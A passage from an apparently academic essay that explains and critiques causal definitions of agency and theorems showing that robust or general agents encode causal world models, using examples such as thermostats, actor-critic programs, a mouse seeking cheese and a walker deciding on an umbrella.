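The fourth assumption, that only decisions adapt because of their effects, is close to the definition. The theorem depends on this claim and so cannot be evidence for it.

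The second assumption requires every agent to choose perfectly in every situation. Detecting a decision requires only that the model includes something the agent wants or a step towards it, that the experimenter can change the agent's best strategy, and that the agent responds. Under these weaker conditions, the algorithms may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

Games with several equilibria are a further difficulty. Hammond and colleagues kept all the equilibria, but Kenton and colleagues assume that the equations for the mechanisms have only one solution. The test for each arrow depends little on this assumption, because it holds every other strategy fixed and needs only the agent's best response to those strategies. The third assumption settles ties between equally good responses.

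Kenton and colleagues give two examples in which the first assumption fails. In one, a person and a robot share a utility, but only the person knows her preferences. The second algorithm treats them as a single agent because terminal arrows connect all their decisions to that utility.

In the other example, the algorithm misses an agent. Suppose a parent writes a note each week saying whether a tidy room will earn money, and the child reads it only after deciding whether to tidy. The parent cares only about whether the room is tidy. The note cannot affect what the child does that week, so if the child's strategy is fixed, the parent has no reason to prefer one note to another. The algorithm therefore doesn't count the note as a decision. The parent may promise money often because the child will learn to expect it, but the second and third assumptions exclude this kind of influence.

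### Thermostats, trained programs and reflexes

Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it. An existing thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone altered its heater to cool the room, and would still turn the heater on in the cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change.

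They reach a similar conclusion about programs trained by reinforcement learning. A program adapts to the effects of its actions during training, but its strategy is usually frozen once training ends. So the training process is an agent, but the finished program generally isn't. An exception is a program that receives a description of the changed world as an input and chooses different actions because of it. Its rule for turning inputs into actions stays the same, but it still adapts in the relevant sense.

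In a comment on the authors' forum post, also called *Discovering Agents*, one reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a strategy, and whether an ant decides to fight because it represents a desire to save its queen. An author replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. He hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", which don't merely inherit their agency from whatever made them. He thought humans would qualify, because they can adapt without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite.

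This reply greatly broadens the definition. If the test allows rerunning evolution, almost any feature of a living thing could count as a decision, and nobody can run that experiment. The result also depends on how long a system has to adapt. A thermostat fails the test if it has an hour, but may pass if the test lasts until the manufacturer releases a new model.

The number of agents can also depend on the model's level of detail. In an *actor-critic* program, the critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor uses those predictions to choose an action. If actions start to have different effects, the critic should change its predictions, but the actor has no reason to change its strategy if the critic's is held fixed. The algorithms therefore find two agents, one that tries to predict accurately and one that tries to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. If the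 model leaves out the critic, they find one agent that acts to get reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate.

A third diagram, which treats only the critic as an agent, is wrong because it suggests that the program isn't trying to influence its reward, when the actor and critic together are. The algorithms avoid this mistake by testing whether the actor adapts.

Each decision in these diagrams belongs to a single agent, as in game theory, so showing both the whole program and its parts as agents requires separate diagrams. Cartesian frames, by contrast, can represent one agent as a subagent of another.

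### Who chooses the variables?

Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds it, and it gives either correct or incorrect readings. The labels depend on which of these variables the model includes:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
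| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three models are reasonable. Someone interested only in the finished thermometer can say the manufacturer chose it to get correct readings. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable is a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes, a choice they call a frame.

Abel and colleagues use this point to argue that agency depends on a frame of reference. They also make the stronger claim that a system can contain an agent under one plausible choice of variables and no agent under another. The thermometer example doesn't establish this, because all three models contain a decision. In the forum discussion, a co-author of *Discovering Agents* expected that coarser variables would change the number of agents but not whether there were any. He had no proof, and the paper says that the level of detail may affect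 whether agents are found at all. The thermostat example supports Abel and colleagues better, because whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the model includes its designers.

Abel and colleagues raise a known problem with inferring goals from behaviour, which is that a payoff of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does. The causal test partly answers this. An agent with such a payoff would be indifferent between all strategies, so under the third assumption it would never switch. If the mouse changes direction when someone moves the cheese, the zero payoff no longer fits. Similarly, their broken thermostat doesn't pass the test merely because someone describes 20 degrees as its goal. Once the variables and permitted interventions are fixed, the modeller can't choose the answer.

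The modeller also has to decide which variables are mechanisms. A reader of the forum post objected that the theory gives no clear rule for this. An author replied that the division follows naturally if a situation repeats. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The payout in one round affects the program's strategy in the next, and how often each machine pays out affects that strategy over many rounds. The ordinary variables are the choice and payout in a single round, while the mechanisms are the program's strategy and the machines' odds.

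The definition works for the mouse, but not for every agent. The first reader pointed out that people can change their strategy after a single event, and that others may take this into account. For example, a negotiator who catches the other side lying may abandon her strategy at once. An event within one round then affects a mechanism, but the definition doesn't allow an arrow from an event to a mechanism.

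A negative result can also be hard to interpret. If someone moves the cheese and the mouse still goes right, the mouse may not be an agent, or it may not have noticed the change. The proof avoids this problem with the assumption that agents can respond to every intervention on a mechanism, but an experimenter would have to check this.

Readers also asked about the running time, which an author estimated would grow with the square of the number of variables. That estimate reflects the number of pairs to test, but for each pair the basic algorithm also goes through all settings of the other variables. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are up to 2⁸ = 256 settings for each of 90 ordered pairs, and mechanisms usually have many more than two values. More efficient methods exist, but they need further assumptions.

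The author said that practical use was secondary. In the author's view, being able to detect agents through causal experiments in principle made the concept more precise, even if nobody could run an algorithm that listed all the agents in an environment. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it also means that the mouse and the other examples are mostly thought experiments, despite the paper's references to empirical data.

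The definition of an agent takes variables, their mechanisms and the ability to measure and set both as primitives, and derives decisions, utilities and agents from them. Because it relies on causes, it is incompatible with Menzies and Price's agency theory of causation. As in Pearl's models, the experimenter who intervenes is outside the diagram.

### What adaptation reveals

An agent only has to adapt to some changes to pass the test. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent adapts well to a very large set of changes, its behaviour contains a causal model of its environment. Levine illustrates the method with a choice between two treatments, but it also works for the umbrella case.

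Suppose an observer knows the payoffs of a walker who cannot see the weather, but doesn't know the probability of rain, r. The observer tells her that someone will force the weather to be sunny with probability m and otherwise leave it alone. The probability of rain is now (1 − m)r, and the walker should stop carrying an umbrella when this probability falls below 0.25. If she always chooses correctly and stops carrying the umbrella at m = 1/6, the observer can infer from her choices that r = 0.25/(5/6) = 0.3.

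The same method can reveal causes. Suppose someone also forces the air pressure to be low, and the walker now switches at m = 1/2. The probability of rain must then be 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Forcing the pressure down raised the probability from 0.3 to 0.5, so pressure affects rain, which we might not be able to infer from ordinary records of the two.

The theorem covers problems with one decision and one utility. It says that the agent's best strategies under all such interventions, and all random mixtures of them, determine the causal diagram and joint distribution of every variable that affects the utility. Its main conditions are these:

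- *The decision doesn't affect the environment.* The walker meets this condition, but the mouse does not, because its choice affects its position.
- *The best strategy depends on the probabilities in the environment.* A walker who sees the weather fails this condition, since she never needs to know how likely rain is.
- *The observer knows the agent's utility function.*
- *The probabilities and payoffs are not finely balanced.* For example, a variable might change how widely payoffs vary without changing their average, so it would never affect the best choice.

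The agent is also told which intervention has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes with unannounced changes must know at least as much as one that is told about them.

A less competent agent yields a less accurate model. If the walker may make any choice whose expected payoff is within 0.2 of the best, she can switch when the probability of rain is anywhere from 0.225 to 0.275, and the observer's estimate of r can range from about 0.27 to 0.33. Richens and Everitt prove that when the agent's losses are small, the error in the model grows in proportion to them. Weak causal relations may be missing from the recovered diagram. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that someone with an accurate enough causal model can work out good strategies for all these changes.

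Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To assess these patients well without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms are related. But the theorem requires good decisions under interventions on every variable in the environment, a stricter standard than doctors usually have to meet. Richens and Everitt expect that adapting to fewer changes would reveal a less complete model.

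They also expected that the first condition could be dropped. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later work, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, whose title suggests that it extends the result to decisions that affect the environment.

### Agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current state and eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible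 agent.

The proof gives the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose an agent on the mouse's ice can always return to the middle square. It has to try to go right 100 times while pursuing one of two goals, arriving there at most r times or arriving more than r times, and its actions show which one it is pursuing. Each attempt works with probability 0.75, so the best agent bets on "more than r" when r is low and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 75. An observer who finds the switching point can infer that the probability is about 0.75.

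If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ is the observer's estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.75, n = 100 and a perfect agent, the error is at most about 0.06. For an agent that does half as well as the best possible one, the bound is about 0.09, and it falls to about 0.009 if the agent can do this for goals with 10,000 steps. Even an agent that often fails must have accurate information about its environment if it can pursue very long goals.

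An agent that cares only about the next state doesn't need this information. To reach the right square on its next move, it only has to know which of two actions is more likely to take it there, and this doesn't determine the probability for either one. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

They also tested a simpler version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

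Savage derived probabilities from an agent's preferences, but these are the agent's beliefs and may be false. Richens and colleagues recover the actual probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment.

The 2025 theorem gives less causal information than the one from 2024. Suppose the state at each step includes both the air pressure and the weather. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination is after each action, even if it doesn't know whether the pressure affects the weather or the reverse. But it needs to know this if it has to cope when someone interferes with the pressure. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

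Neither theorem shows that an agent uses a model to make decisions. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem, and an observer could extract the same probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the strategy encodes a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous and that even a strategy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

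Richens and colleagues also left open what an agent must know if it can see only part of the environment. Later papers on this question include *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which concerns robust decisions under uncertainty.
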